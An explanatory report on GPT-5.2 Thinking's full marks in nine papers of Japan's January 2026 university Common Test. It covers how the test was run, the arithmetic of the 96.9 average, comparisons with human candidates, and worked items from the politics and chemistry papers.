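# GPT-5.2 Thinking's full marks in nine subjects of Japan's January 2026 university entrance exam

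## The exam, its nine subjects and the model that sat them

In January 2026 the newspaper Nikkei and the Tokyo AI company LifePrompt gave 15 papers of Japan's national university entrance exam to GPT-5.2 Thinking, a language model from the American company OpenAI. The model scored full marks in nine: Mathematics I and A; Mathematics II, B and C; Chemistry; Basic Physics; Basic Chemistry; Basic Biology; Basic Earth Science; Civics with Politics and Economics; and Informatics I.

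ChatGPT, through which most people use OpenAI's models, had never before earned full marks in nine subjects, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026). The article, which draws on the Kyodo news agency, puts the accuracy over all 15 papers at 97%. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro answered the same 15 subjects, according to GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026), a short report based on one by Nikkei.

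### The Common Test

The exam is the Common Test for University Admissions. The National Center for University Entrance Examinations (大学入試センター) writes and marks it, and the universities run the test sites. According to the rules for the January 2026 sitting (大学入試センター, *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト実施要項*, 2025), the exam is meant to assess how well applicants have mastered the basics of high school and whether they have the abilities that university study requires. Everyone answers the same questions on the same dates.

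The center counted 496,237 applicants for the 2026 exam, including 420,311 in their last year of school and 71,310 who had graduated earlier, according to *共通テスト志願者数は昨年並みの49.6万人！* (2025) by the publisher Obunsha's education research office (旺文社 教育情報センター). About 464,000 people sat the exam, make-up dates included, according to the office's *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026).

Each university requests its own applicants' scores from the center and decides how to use them. According to 森下, an official of the center, in *令和７年度大学入学共通テストについて*, 838 institutions used the 2025 exam, including about nine in ten of Japan's four-year universities. An applicant to a national or public university typically needs eight subjects, and nearly six in ten candidates in 2026 sat eight or more. Many universities combine the result with their own second-stage written exam, graded by people. The center writes the Common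 Test with that combination in mind, according to its question-writing policy, *令和7年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト出題教科・科目の出題方法等及び大学入学共通テスト問題作成方針について* (大学入試センター, 2023). Questions that require a full proof or an essay can appear only in the second stage.

The exam offers 21 subjects over one weekend, in seven areas: Japanese, geography and history, civics, mathematics, science, foreign languages and information. On Saturday 17 January, geography, history and civics shared the morning, starting at 9:30 for candidates taking two subjects and at 10:40 for those taking one. Japanese followed at 13:00, foreign languages at 15:20 and English listening at 17:20. Science filled Sunday morning, with the same two start times, followed by Mathematics I and A at 13:00, Mathematics II, B and C at 15:00 and Informatics I at 17:00. The model earned eight of its nine full scores in Sunday's subjects and none in Saturday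 afternoon's language tests.

The questions soon become public. According to a notice from 長崎県 (2025), the prefecture of Nagasaki, organisers would hand out the booklet for the civics session from 11:40 on the Saturday, the minute the session ended. The center publishes the correct answers and the points for each item soon after the exam, so anybody with the booklets and access to a model can score the model.

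### Bubbles and digits

Candidates fill in numbered bubbles on a mark sheet, and nobody grades their working. Most questions are multiple choice, and a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

A few items form linked pairs, in which the right answer to the second depends on the candidate's answer to the first. The 2026 politics paper had one at answers 21 and 22, listed in the answer tables of *2026年共通テスト 小問別正答率* (石井, 2026). Candidates earned its four points only by marking 1 and then 4, or 2 and then 3.

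In mathematics, the question text instead contains lettered boxes, each of which takes a single digit or a minus sign. If the answer is 27 and there are two boxes, the candidate marks 2 in one and 7 in the other, and both must be right to earn any points. The last answer in Mathematics I and A filled six boxes (4, 9, 2, 2, 7, 0) and was worth 2 points. A person guessing at random among ten digits would get a two-box answer right about once in a hundred attempts and a six-box answer about once in a million. The minus sign makes the odds slightly worse.

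In some boxes, though, the candidate enters the number of an option from a list, which is much easier to guess. Obunsha's analysts counted 66 such marks in Mathematics II, B and C in 2026, up from 45 the year before. In Mathematics I and A, list items carried 31 of the 60 points in the first two questions, according to the breakdown in *大学入試 数学 2026 分析と対策* by 木村 (2026), a teacher at the Kawaijuku cram school. Guessing is still a poor strategy in mathematics, but the digit boxes make it hard in only part of each paper.

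### The nine papers

The table lists the papers in timetable order, with the science papers grouped because they share a slot. The candidate numbers and averages are the center's final figures, from a compilation by 旺文社 教育情報センター. The last column, from the same compilation, gives the lowest score in the top band, which holds roughly the best 4% of candidates.

| Paper | Full marks | Time allowed | Candidates | Human average | Top band starts at |
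|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civics with Politics and Economics | 100 | 60 min | 143,238 | 63.59 | 91 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 60 min | 181,584 | 56.86 | 94 |
| Basic Physics | 50 | 60 min for two basic papers | 18,486 | 34.68 | 50 |
| Basic Chemistry | 50 | 60 min for two basic papers | 89,094 | 28.58 | 46 |
| Basic Biology | 50 | 60 min for two basic papers | 114,187 | 36.46 | 50 |
| Basic Earth Science | 50 | 60 min for two basic papers | 48,438 | 28.17 | 43 |
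| Mathematics I and A | 100 | 70 min | 343,000 | 47.20 | 82 |
| Mathematics II, B and C | 100 | 70 min | 317,586 | 54.52 | 92 |
| Informatics I | 100 | 60 min | 305,202 | 56.59 | 85 |

A full score means more in some subjects than in others. In Basic Physics and Basic Biology, only full marks reached the top band, so about one candidate in 25 did as well as the model. In Mathematics I and A, 82 was enough for the equivalent band, so full marks must have been far rarer.

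Four of the nine are basic science papers, worth 50 points each, half of a full science paper. 大学入試センター lists them as four parts of a single subject, and a candidate answers two of them in one 60-minute slot for a total of 100 points. By that count, the model's nine full scores cover six of the 21 subjects and add up to 700 points. No human candidate could have matched all nine, because the rules allow a person to take at most seven of these papers (two basic science papers, Chemistry and the other four).

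The basic papers cover introductory courses such as Basic Physics, and the full papers cover the specialist courses that build on them. The center's writers design the basic papers to test understanding of fundamental concepts, scientific investigation of everyday problems, and the use of mathematics to organise data. In the full papers they look for deeper understanding and may ask candidates to analyse experimental results or phenomena they have not met before. Among candidates who took one science subject, 82% chose the basic papers. Obunsha's analysts describe this group as mainly applicants to humanities courses at national and public universities, with some applying for fields such as nursing. Most science applicants took two full papers, and three quarters of those pairs were Physics with Chemistry.

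Chemistry is the only full science paper in which GPT-5.2 Thinking scored full marks. The full Physics and Biology papers are not among the nine, and the model's full marks in physics are only at the introductory level. The absence of Physics matters more because it was the hard paper of 2026. Its human average fell by 13.41 points to 45.55, the lowest on record. Obunsha's analysts noticed that it had many problems of a kind that textbooks and exercise books seldom contain and that memorised knowledge alone would not solve. The Chemistry average, by contrast, rose by 11.52 points from a record low in 2025.

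### Unfamiliar material by design

The National Center for University Entrance Examinations (大学入試センター) wants to test whether candidates can use their knowledge in unfamiliar situations, so under its policy the exam may use material that textbooks do not cover. The center also tells its question writers to include scenes of learning in the papers, following the national curriculum's emphasis on active and collaborative study. In such a scene, pupils might find a problem in daily life, work through data about it, and explain what they found.

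The policy then covers each subject. In mathematics, question writers may use a theorem that isn't in the textbooks if candidates can derive it from what they have learned. For politics and economics, they consider statistics and discussions among people with different positions. Informatics I uses a program notation that the center devised so that candidates can follow it at first sight, whichever programming language their school taught. According to 森下's figures for 2025, some 460 people in 28 subcommittees write the questions and about 260 others check them.

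The results can look odd to someone who remembers a plainer exam. In the 2026 Mathematics I and A paper, two fictional pupils, Taro and Hanako, discuss a problem on quadratic functions, and the data question has pupils carrying out an inquiry. 木村 puts the trigonometry and plane geometry questions under a heading that translates roughly as "leaving it all to the candidate", which covers questions where candidates retrace a line of thought or find most of the approach themselves. Many geography, history and civics questions include documents, graphs, maps, photographs or illustrations, and the amount of text favours fast readers. Informatics I had more text and figures than the year before, and Obunsha's analysts suspect that some candidates ran out of time. In *大学入試 情報Ⅰ 2026 分析と対策*, the Kawaijuku teacher 加賀 (2026) cites a question near the start of that paper as an example of the policy on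 unfamiliar material.

"Unfamiliar" here means unfamiliar to the 18-year-olds the center's writers have in mind, who know their textbooks and not much beyond them. A language model has trained on a vast amount of text, and a theorem that no Japanese school teaches may well have appeared in it many times. Long dialogues are also less of an obstacle for a model that processes text quickly than for a tired teenager at five on a Sunday afternoon. Figures can be harder for the model, because it can use a graph only if it receives it in a usable form.

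### GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in three versions on 11 December 2025, five weeks before the exam. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) recommends Instant for quick everyday questions, Thinking for complex work such as step-by-step mathematics or questions about uploaded files, and Pro for difficult questions where a better answer justifies the wait.

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. A model that answers immediately has to solve the problem with few or no intermediate steps. Before answering, GPT-5.2 Thinking generates a long stretch of working, in which it can split a problem into steps, carry intermediate results forward and go back when two of them conflict. The working earns no credit on a mark sheet, but it helps the model get the digits right. Developers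 control the amount of working with a reasoning effort setting, and OpenAI added a new top level, xhigh, with GPT-5.2.

Such a model can receive an exam page as extracted text or as an image. Extracted text preserves the wording but omits circuit diagrams and curves unless somebody describes them, and formulas can come out scrambled. With an image, software typically cuts the page into small patches and converts each into numbers, which the model processes together with the prompt's tokens. This preserves the diagrams, but the model may misread a small label or misjudge where a line crosses an axis. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking as its strongest vision model yet.

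The model had already scored near the maximum on some well-known mathematics and science tests. OpenAI reported 100% on AIME 2025, an American competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The previous model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, had scored 94%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, the new model scored 92.4%, against 88.1% for its predecessor. Its makers wrote the questions so that a web search would help little. OpenAI ran both tests without tools and at maximum reasoning effort. It also noted that its research set-up can produce slightly different output from the ChatGPT that customers use.

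Like the Common Test, both tests mark only the answer, which is a short number or a choice from a list, and not the reasoning behind it. The model scored much lower on FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems, even with the programming language Python available as a tool. It solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers and 14.6% in the fourth. In *GPT‑5.2 による科学と数学の前進* (2025), a companion article on science and mathematics, OpenAI credited the model with following long chains of logic and keeping quantities consistent. It also warned that even advanced models make mistakes or rely on unstated assumptions, and that experts need to check the results.

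Given the model's AIME score, full marks in two school mathematics papers were plausible beforehand. It was harder to predict whether the model would complete whole Japanese papers, with their tables, graphs and conversations between pupils, without a mistake.

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking. On 4 March 2026, less than three months after GPT-5.2's release, the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported that OpenAI had announced GPT-5.3 Instant.

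## How the January 2026 test was run and what it scored

The exam ended on the evening of Sunday 18 January. LifePrompt had results for 15 papers by Tuesday 20 January, when Nikkei and Kyodo both reported them. Kyodo's story, which Japan Today carried, describes the test as LifePrompt's own and includes comments from the head of the company. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed Nikkei's account, and the Romanian financial daily Bursa drew on Xinhua's report for *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* (2026). The Kyodo and Nikkei accounts both give nine full scores and an overall result of about 97%. They differ on what the scores from earlier years measure, and neither gives much detail about how the test was run.

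### The procedure

Kyodo reported that LifePrompt blocked access to search engines, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Otherwise the result would mean little, since a chatbot with web access could have looked up the published answers. ChatGPT can also write and run short programs, which would help with long calculations in the mathematics papers. Kyodo's phrase "using only data stored itself" suggests that the model had no such help, but the story doesn't mention programs.

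Neither Kyodo nor Bursa reported how the team entered the questions. Three months later, LifePrompt gave the same model the University of Tokyo's and Kyoto University's own entrance exams as image data, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026). It would have been natural to do the same in January, though the article mentions images only for those two universities' exams. Nikkei's findings also suggest that the team used images. The models handled standard geometric shapes and graphs well but lost points on world maps, so they must have received the maps in some form. Images are by far the most likely, since anyone describing a map in words would be doing much of the candidate's work. The team may also have supplied the text of the questions separately, in which case the model would not have had to read small print from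 an image.

The Common Test has no essays, so it was easy to mark. LifePrompt totalled the scores itself, according to The Straits Times. For the universities' own exams, it needed teachers from Kawaijuku to grade the essays. Neither Kyodo nor Bursa gave the model's answers to individual questions, so readers can't check the marking from their reports.

Several other details are missing from both accounts:

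- The instructions. A prompt that explains the lettered boxes in the mathematics papers, for example, could prevent mistakes that have nothing to do with mathematics.
- The reasoning effort setting. A setting below the maximum, which OpenAI used for its own tests, might have produced more errors.
- The number of attempts. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the best of several runs would flatter it. GPT-5.2 fell short of full marks on the same exam's mathematics in a separate trial for Toyo Keizai's *AIも間違えた2026共通テストの問題* (2026).
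- The time taken. The model may or may not have kept to the limits set for human candidates.

### Which 15 papers

Kyodo and Bursa did not list the 15 papers either, but it is possible to work out most of them. Nine are the papers with full marks. Japanese is the tenth, because Kyodo reported its score, and geography is almost certainly the eleventh, because Nikkei and LifePrompt named it as a weak subject. English is very likely the twelfth. LifePrompt calculated a score for the subjects that applicants to one University of Tokyo course usually choose, and those applicants need a foreign language. (If English was included, the team also had to decide what to do about the listening test, which candidates hear as a recording. It could have played the audio to a model, pasted in the script or left that part out.)

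That leaves three places and at least four obvious subjects to fill them: Japanese history, world history, and the full Physics and Biology papers. Bursa includes physics and biology among the subjects in which the models excelled, but the full marks in Basic Physics and Basic Biology would be enough to justify that. So GPT-5.2 Thinking may have lost points on the full Physics paper, which human candidates found so hard in 2026, or it may not have been tested on it.

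Bursa compares the 15 subjects with the exam's total of 21, which overstates the coverage. The total counts the four basic science papers as one subject, so by that count the model took 12 of the 21.

### The arithmetic of 96.9

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored an average of 96.9 out of 100. According to GMT8 Press, the team converted each paper's score to a 100-point scale and averaged the 15 results. Kyodo's "accuracy rate of 97 percent" is presumably the same number, rounded. The average measures points earned, which could differ from the share of questions answered correctly because questions carry different numbers of points.

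An average of 96.9 across fifteen papers makes 1,453.5 points out of 1,500. The nine full scores account for 900 of those points, which leaves 553.5 for the other six papers, or about 92 each. Kyodo reported that Japanese had the lowest score, at 90%.

| Papers | Number | Converted points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks | 9 | 900 | 100 |
| Japanese | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| The remaining papers | 5 | 463.5 | 92.7 |
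| All | 15 | 1,453.5 | 96.9 |

The model therefore scored between 90 and 100 on each of the five remaining papers, with an average just under 93. Rounding in the published figures could move that average by a few tenths of a point. The model lost 46.5 converted points in all, about 10 of them in Japanese.

Converting every paper to 100 points also gives a 50-point basic science paper the same weight as a full one. This helps the model, which got full marks in all four basic science papers. Together they make up 400 of the 1,500 converted points, or 27%. If they counted for 50 points each, as they do in the exam, the average would fall from 96.9 to 96.4. Japanese is worth 200 points in the exam, so the conversion halves the weight of the model's worst subject. Restoring its full weight as well gives an average of about 96.0, if the remaining five papers carry 100 points each. The choice of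 scale therefore changes the average by only roughly one point.

Satoshi Endo, the head of LifePrompt, told Kyodo that better processing and reading had brought the full marks in mathematics. He thought the model scored 90% in the Japanese paper because it still couldn't adequately organise information written in Japanese. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored full marks in politics and economics and in Informatics I, which are also in Japanese and have plenty of text to organise. Unlike those papers, the Japanese paper asks candidates to interpret fiction and to read classical Japanese and classical Chinese. Kyodo gave only the total for the Japanese paper, not a breakdown by question that would show where the model lost marks.

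### Compared with human candidates

Nikkei put the average human score in the 15 subjects at 58.1, according to Bursa. That is 38.8 points below GPT-5.2 Thinking and 33.3 below Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which averaged 91.4.

The 58.1 was an estimate, since the center released its final results only on 5 February, as 旺文社 教育情報センター noted. It seems to have been reasonable. The human average over the nine papers on which GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks was 59.4 in the final figures, with the basic papers doubled to 100 points. Combining that with Nikkei's estimate gives an average of about 56 for the other six. This is approximate because it mixes January and February figures, but people evidently found the nine papers only slightly easier than the rest.

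How hard people find a paper is a poor guide to where the model lost points. Obunsha's analysts said that Japanese, Informatics I, Mathematics I and A, and Physics had become harder and pulled the 2026 averages down. GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in two of these four papers and its worst score in another.

The 58.1 average is a composite of different groups, because each paper's average comes from the people who chose that paper. It combines future engineers in Chemistry with applicants to humanities courses in Basic Biology, and includes many people who were never aiming at a selective university. Successful applicants provide a more demanding comparison. Kawaijuku estimated that a score of 89% in the 2026 exam gave an applicant an even chance of admission to Human Sciences I, a highly competitive course at the University of Tokyo. Kyodo reported that the model scored 97% in the subjects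 those applicants typically choose, which is about 8 points above a borderline applicant to that course and nearly 39 above the 58.1 average.

### Earlier attempts

In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot project, which tested an AI system on university entrance questions with the aim of getting it into the University of Tokyo. The institute gave up on that goal in 2016. *共通テストで示されたAIの圧倒的な能力*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, gives the system's final deviation score as about 57. Japanese schools use this scale to rank pupils, with 50 as the average and 10 points as one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, 57 is better than roughly three candidates in four. The system did well in some subjects, but its results across the whole exam were too weak for the University of Tokyo.

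LifePrompt's own series starts with the January 2024 exam, which falls in Japan's fiscal year 2023. Kyodo reports scores of 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026.

The sources disagree about what these percentages cover. Kyodo describes all three as scores in the subjects typically chosen by applicants to Human Sciences I. Bursa treats 66 and 91 as overall averages that preceded the 96.9, and Toyo Keizai likewise compares the 96.9% over 15 subjects with an initial score of about 66%. ReseMom, a Japanese education news site, reported in 2025 that ChatGPT had scored over 90%, a gain of 24.4 points on the year before. That gain is consistent with Kyodo's rounded figures (66.4 and 90.8, for example, differ by 24.4), so ReseMom is probably describing the same series, but its report doesn't establish which subjects the series covers.

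Kyodo's version is more believable because it alone specifies a set of subjects and gives the 97% for that set separately from the 97% for all 15 papers. The two 2026 figures are almost identical, so a reporter could easily have attached the older scores to the wrong one. The exam had also changed. Informatics I and the present Mathematics II, B and C paper both date from the 2025 sitting, so no score from 2024 could cover the same 15 papers. The safest reading is that 66, 91 and 97 are scores from three successive years in the subjects one kind of applicant takes, and that the 96.9 has no exact counterpart in the earlier runs. The improvement is very large on either reading.

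A change in the type of model may account for much of the jump between 2024 and 2025. LifePrompt used GPT-4 in 2024 and o1 in 2025 to take the University of Tokyo's own exam, according to The Straits Times. GPT-4 answers straight away, while o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, like GPT-5.2 Thinking in type. LifePrompt probably used the same models for the Common Test in those years, although the article names them only for the university's exam.

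Kyodo described the 2026 result as ChatGPT's first full score, which means it had not scored full marks in any subject in 2024 or 2025. Kyodo and ReseMom gave only overall percentages for those years, so it is unclear how close the 2025 model came to full marks in each of the nine subjects.

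## The politics and economics paper of 17 January

Civics with Politics and Economics combines two school courses. Every high-school pupil takes Civics, while Politics and Economics is an elective that covers many of the same topics in more depth. In a forecast for teachers, the textbook publisher 帝国書院 expected the 2026 paper to keep the earlier split of 25 points for Civics and 75 for Politics and Economics. The points in 石井's tables of item success rates fit this split, with 25 in the first two large questions and 75 in the other four.

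| Question | Points | Items | Average item success rate | Success rate on hardest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 73.53% | 60.77% |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 71.23% | 40.62% |
| 3 | 19 | 6 | 67.50% | 61.18% |
| 4 | 19 | 6 | 63.31% | 49.35% |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 53.36% | 30.38% |
| 6 | 19 | 6 | 55.91% | 25.25% |

The paper has 32 items, 28 worth 3 points each and four worth 4. There is no partial credit, so a score of 100 means GPT-5.2 Thinking got every item right.

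People did worse on the last two questions than on the first four. The last two must have had harder items. Some people may have run short of time, but that can't be the main reason, because 92.43% still got the fourth item of Question 6 right.

### Recall and reading

Civics with Ethics, a related paper, seems to have had the same first two questions, since the correct answers and points match for all eight items. This allows a comparison between two groups of candidates who had prepared for different electives.

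The groups did about equally well on three of the eight items, with success rates between 88% and 96%. Candidates could probably answer those items from the material in the booklet. On the second item of Question 1, 60.77% of the politics and economics group answered correctly, against 36.37% of the ethics group. The politics and economics group also did better on the third item of Question 2 (61.69% against 43.10%), but the ethics group did better on the first item of that question (57.87% against 40.62%).

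The most likely explanation is that these three items depended on knowledge that one elective covers better than the other. 帝国書院 notes that Civics overlaps heavily with Politics and Economics but also includes religion and philosophy, which lead into Ethics. If this explanation is right, recalled knowledge made a difference of around 20 percentage points on some items, even in a part of the paper meant for all candidates. A language model has an advantage here because its training text covers both electives.

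Obunsha's analysts say the social-studies papers reward understanding of why things matter, and the ability to apply it to sources, more than memory for minor terms and dates.

The practice sheets of いちごドリルプリント (Ichigo Drill Print), an unofficial series with questions modelled on past exams, are a rough guide to the topics of 2026. Its questions tagged 2026 cover trade in services, economies of scale in utilities such as water and gas, and the return of holding companies to Japan in the late 1990s. Another sheet covers the International Court of Justice, the ASEAN Regional Forum and the number of local public employees, which fell for years and has recently begun to rise. The tags are the publisher's own, and the drills are cruder than the exam Obunsha's analysts describe, because most only require the name of something.

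One drill concerns the way the World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes. The question describes a rule under which a panel's report takes effect unless all members unanimously oppose it, and candidates must pick the name of the rule from four options. The answer is "negative consensus". To see why the rule matters, a candidate has to take a few further steps:

1. Under ordinary consensus, one objection is enough to block a decision, so a country that lost a case could block the report against it.
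2. Under negative consensus, blocking the report takes an objection from every member.
3. "Every member" includes the country that won, which has no reason to object.
4. The losing country therefore can't stall, and adoption is close to automatic.

Someone who has only memorised the term could answer the drill but would struggle to say what happens next in a dispute described in an exam question.

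A second drill on the same sheet, modelled on a Common Test from 2025 or later, requires simple economic reasoning. When market interest rates rise, the price of securities issued earlier at lower rates falls. Suppose a bond will pay its owner 100 yen of principal and 1 yen of interest in a year. While new bonds also pay 1%, the old one is worth 100 yen. If new bonds start to pay 2%, a buyer can turn 100 yen into 102 and will no longer pay 100 yen for the old bond. Its price falls to 101 ÷ 1.02, or about 99.02 yen, at which it also returns 2%. Students need to know that a bond's payments are fixed and infer that buyers compare it with the alternatives. People who skip that inference can easily conclude that higher rates make all bonds more valuable.

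Court cases require more detailed recall. One sheet includes the Supreme Court's ruling that a city in Okinawa violated the separation of religion and state by providing free land for a Confucian temple. One of the wrong options is the Sorachibuto shrine case, in which the city of Sunagawa in Hokkaido also provided free land to a religious facility, so candidates who remember only that a city gave free use of its land can't tell the two cases apart.

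All of this would probably be easy for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rules, rulings and institutions are public, widely described and mostly years old, so the block on web search would have done little harm. A model is more likely to lack recent statistics, but the exam generally prints the figures candidates need.

### Items with two right answers

Answers 9 and 10 are a linked pair, like answers 21 and 22. In each pair, a candidate picks one of two positions, and either can earn the full 4 points. For answers 9 and 10, the center accepts 1 followed by 5, or 2 followed by 2. Because each pair has two correct solutions, four different answer sheets can score 100.

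A candidate who marks 1 for answer 9 and 2 for answer 10 gets no marks for the pair, although both numbers appear in the answer key. A model that treated the two answers as separate questions could lose the marks in the same way. A mismatch is less likely if a language model answers them in order, because its first answer is part of the input when it generates the second. Whoever marks the sheet also has to check the two answers together.

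Most candidates coped with the linked format. According to 石井's figures, 77.51% got the first pair right and 74.48% the second, making them the fifth and seventh easiest of the 32 items. Guessing explains little of this. The second bubble of the first pair has at least five options, because 5 can be correct, so a person who picked a position and then guessed would succeed at most one time in five. Only 43.44% of Japanese history candidates got the linked pair in their paper right, so the difficulty seems to come from the content rather than the linking.

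### The items most people missed

Six of the 32 items, worth 18 points together, had success rates below 50%. A candidate who missed only these six would score 82.

The hardest item was the second in Question 6, where 25.25% of candidates chose the correct answer, option 1. If the item had four options, random guessing would produce almost the same result. Some candidates presumably knew the answer, in which case the others did worse than chance. That usually happens when a wrong option looks right to people with partial knowledge.

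The first item of Question 5 differs in that candidates did nearly twice as well as they would have by guessing. Its success rate was 30.38%. The correct answer was option 6, so the item had at least six options and a guess would succeed at most 17% of the time. Question writers often create six or more options by combining several judgements into one answer, for example by having candidates match three countries to three rows of a table. Such an item is harder than any of its parts. A person who is right about each of three independent judgements 67% of the time gets all three right only 30% of the time.

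If this reading of the numbers is right, each of these items calls for something a reasoning model is good at. Reliable recall helps it avoid a tempting wrong option, and written working lets it settle each judgement separately before combining them. This explanation is inferred from the human results, and the testers did not report it.

### The human results

The 143,238 candidates averaged 63.59, up from 62.66 in 2025. Obunsha's analysts describe the social-studies results as stable, with all five main papers averaging above 60. The middle fifth of candidates in politics and economics scored between 59 and 69, and about 11% scored 85 or more. A candidate could miss three 3-point items and still reach the top band, which started at 91.

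The paper had the most candidates of any social-studies subject on the day, one more than geography, though geography overtook it once the make-up exams were counted. Around 90,000 candidates took it as one of two social-studies subjects, most often with Japanese history. Obunsha's analysts see it as a popular second subject for people applying to humanities courses at national and public universities. Many candidates therefore took two 60-minute papers in the same morning session, both with a lot to read.

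The models had less trouble with the reading load. They worked within the exam's time limits, according to *日 대입시험서 챗GPT 9과목 ‘만점’…제미나이 꺾었다* in the South Korean newspaper 세계일보. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 finished some papers in as little as four minutes and needed up to 20 for mathematics and Japanese. GPT-5.2 Thinking took two or three times as long, but the article doesn't give the model's time for politics and economics.

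### Compared with history and geography

This was the only social-studies paper in which GPT-5.2 Thinking scored full marks. 세계일보 reports 97% for Japanese history and 91% for geography. Both papers are marked out of 100, and every item is worth 3 or 4 points, so the model must have missed one 3-point item in Japanese history and three in geography.

| Paper | Items | Human average | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Items missed |
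|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civics with Politics and Economics | 32 | 63.59 | 100 | 0 |
| Japanese history | 33 | 62.29 | 97 | 1 |
| Geography | 30 | 61.87 | 91 | 3 |

The gap between politics and Japanese history is a single item, which is too small to need an explanation. The model missed one of the 65 items on the two papers combined. A model with that error rate on every item would get full marks on a 32-item paper about 60% of the time. On another attempt, it might have scored 100 in history and 97 in politics.

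GPT-5.2 Thinking's errors in geography are harder to attribute to luck. At the same error rate, the chance of missing three or more of 30 items is about 1%. Gemini and Claude also did badly in geography, scoring 82% and 72%. Difficulty for human examinees doesn't explain the errors either, since the human averages on the three papers are within two points of one another.

세계일보 gives no explanation from the testers for the full marks in politics and economics, but it reports that all three models struggled with coloured maps of Japan's prefectures and with questions that combine maps and graphs. The most plausible reason for the better result in politics is that fewer questions depend on maps. Much of the subject concerns rules, institutions and economic relationships, which can be fully described in words. Its statistics usually come as tables or as graphs with printed labels, and a model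 that reads the labels correctly has most of the information it needs. In geography, the answer may depend on where a shaded area is.

Japanese history falls somewhere in between. 帝国書院 expected many of its questions to use historical documents, pictures, family trees, maps, graphs and tables. The model evidently answered nearly all of these correctly, although the one item it missed may have involved a figure.

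The Common Test's mark-sheet format probably helped in history as well, because the printed options narrow down what a question could mean. 황 (2026) reported in *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아* that when the same model wrote essay answers for the University of Tokyo's and Kyoto University's exams, graders found weaknesses in how it selected information, built sentences and understood the intent of questions.

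It is unclear whether the team also tested world history. 세계일보 mentions a Physics score for Gemini, so Physics was very likely among the 15 papers, which leaves one unidentified. If the remaining paper was world history, GPT-5.2 Thinking lost points on it too.

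## Chemistry and the four basic science papers of 18 January

The model's other eight full scores came from papers that candidates sat on Sunday 18 January. Five of those papers were in the morning science session. Four teachers went through that session's questions one by one in *理科 2026 分析と対策* (2026), a booklet from the textbook publisher Keirinkan (啓林館). Three teach at the Kawaijuku cram school and the fourth at Azabu, a private school in Tokyo.

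Their descriptions show candidates recalling facts, completing calculations, and reading values or trends from figures, often within a single item. The item success rates come from 石井's tables, which cover all candidates. The percentages of people who chose a particular wrong option come from Kawaijuku's follow-up survey, whose figures can differ from the official ones by a percentage point or two.

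Kyodo and Bursa published no working by GPT-5.2 Thinking for any of these papers, so its route to the answers is unknown.

### Chemistry

Chemistry had five large questions worth 20 points each. The first two covered theory, including bonding, gases, electrolysis and reaction rates. The third mixed inorganic chemistry with more theory, the fourth covered organic compounds, and the fifth covered everyday materials.

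The 2026 paper was comparatively easy. Its average of 56.86 was the highest since the Common Test began in 2021, ahead of 54.77 in 2024. No item had a success rate below 30%, compared with five in 2025. 西, who analysed the paper for the booklet, found more questions on basic knowledge and fewer that required difficult reasoning.

In one calculation, candidates had to find the rate constant for the decomposition of dinitrogen pentoxide (N₂O₅), and 45.07% succeeded. The rate constant links the speed of a reaction to the concentration of the reactant. A practice question on the same reaction, in いちごドリルプリント's *高校化学プリント（過去問類似） 物質の変化（酸塩基・酸化還元） No.5* (2026), shows the method. The publisher labels it as similar to a question from 2026. In that practice question, the concentration of N₂O₅ falls by 3.24 mol/L over 10 minutes and averages 10.8 mol/L. The reaction follows v = k[N₂O₅], where v is the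 rate, k is the rate constant and the square brackets mean concentration.

1. The rate is the fall in concentration divided by the time: 3.24 ÷ 10 = 0.324 mol/L per minute.
2. Putting the rate and the average concentration into the rule gives 0.324 = k × 10.8.
3. So k = 0.324 ÷ 10.8 = 0.030 per minute.

The three wrong options, 0.30, 3.3 and 33, each match a particular mistake. A candidate who forgets to divide by the 10 minutes gets 0.30, one who divides the wrong way round in the last step gets 33, and one who does both gets 3.3. The arithmetic is simple, but candidates have to keep track of what each number stands for.

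Using an average concentration is a good approximation here, although the reaction slows as N₂O₅ is used up. If 10.8 is the midpoint between the starting and final values, the concentration falls from 12.42 to 9.18 mol/L, and the exact formula gives k = ln(12.42 ÷ 9.18) ÷ 10 = 0.0302.

The hardest item in the paper was also a calculation. An acid and an alcohol react to form an ester and water, and candidates had to find the equilibrium constant, which describes the balance the mixture settles into. Only 30.12% got it right. According to 西, 31% chose the option that results from leaving water out of the formula.

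An example with invented amounts shows why water matters. Suppose 1 mol of acid and 1 mol of alcohol react until the mixture contains ⅔ mol of ester. It then also contains ⅔ mol of water, ⅓ mol of acid and ⅓ mol of alcohol. The constant is the product of the ester and water concentrations divided by the product of the acid and alcohol concentrations, or (⅔ × ⅔) ÷ (⅓ × ⅓) = 4. The volume of the mixture cancels out. Without water in the formula, the volume does not cancel, and the result for a one-litre mixture would be 6. Pupils probably leave water out of habit, having learned to omit it for dilute solutions in water, where its concentration barely changes. In this reaction water is a product, and its concentration changes as much as the ester's.

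Two answers in the organic question can be worked through in full, because the booklet describes the task and the official key has the answers. Candidates had to count the structural isomers of alkenes with the formula C₄H₈ and then say how many of them have stereoisomers. An alkene is a hydrocarbon with a carbon–carbon double bond. Structural isomers have the same atoms joined in a different order, while stereoisomers have them joined in the same order but arranged differently in space.

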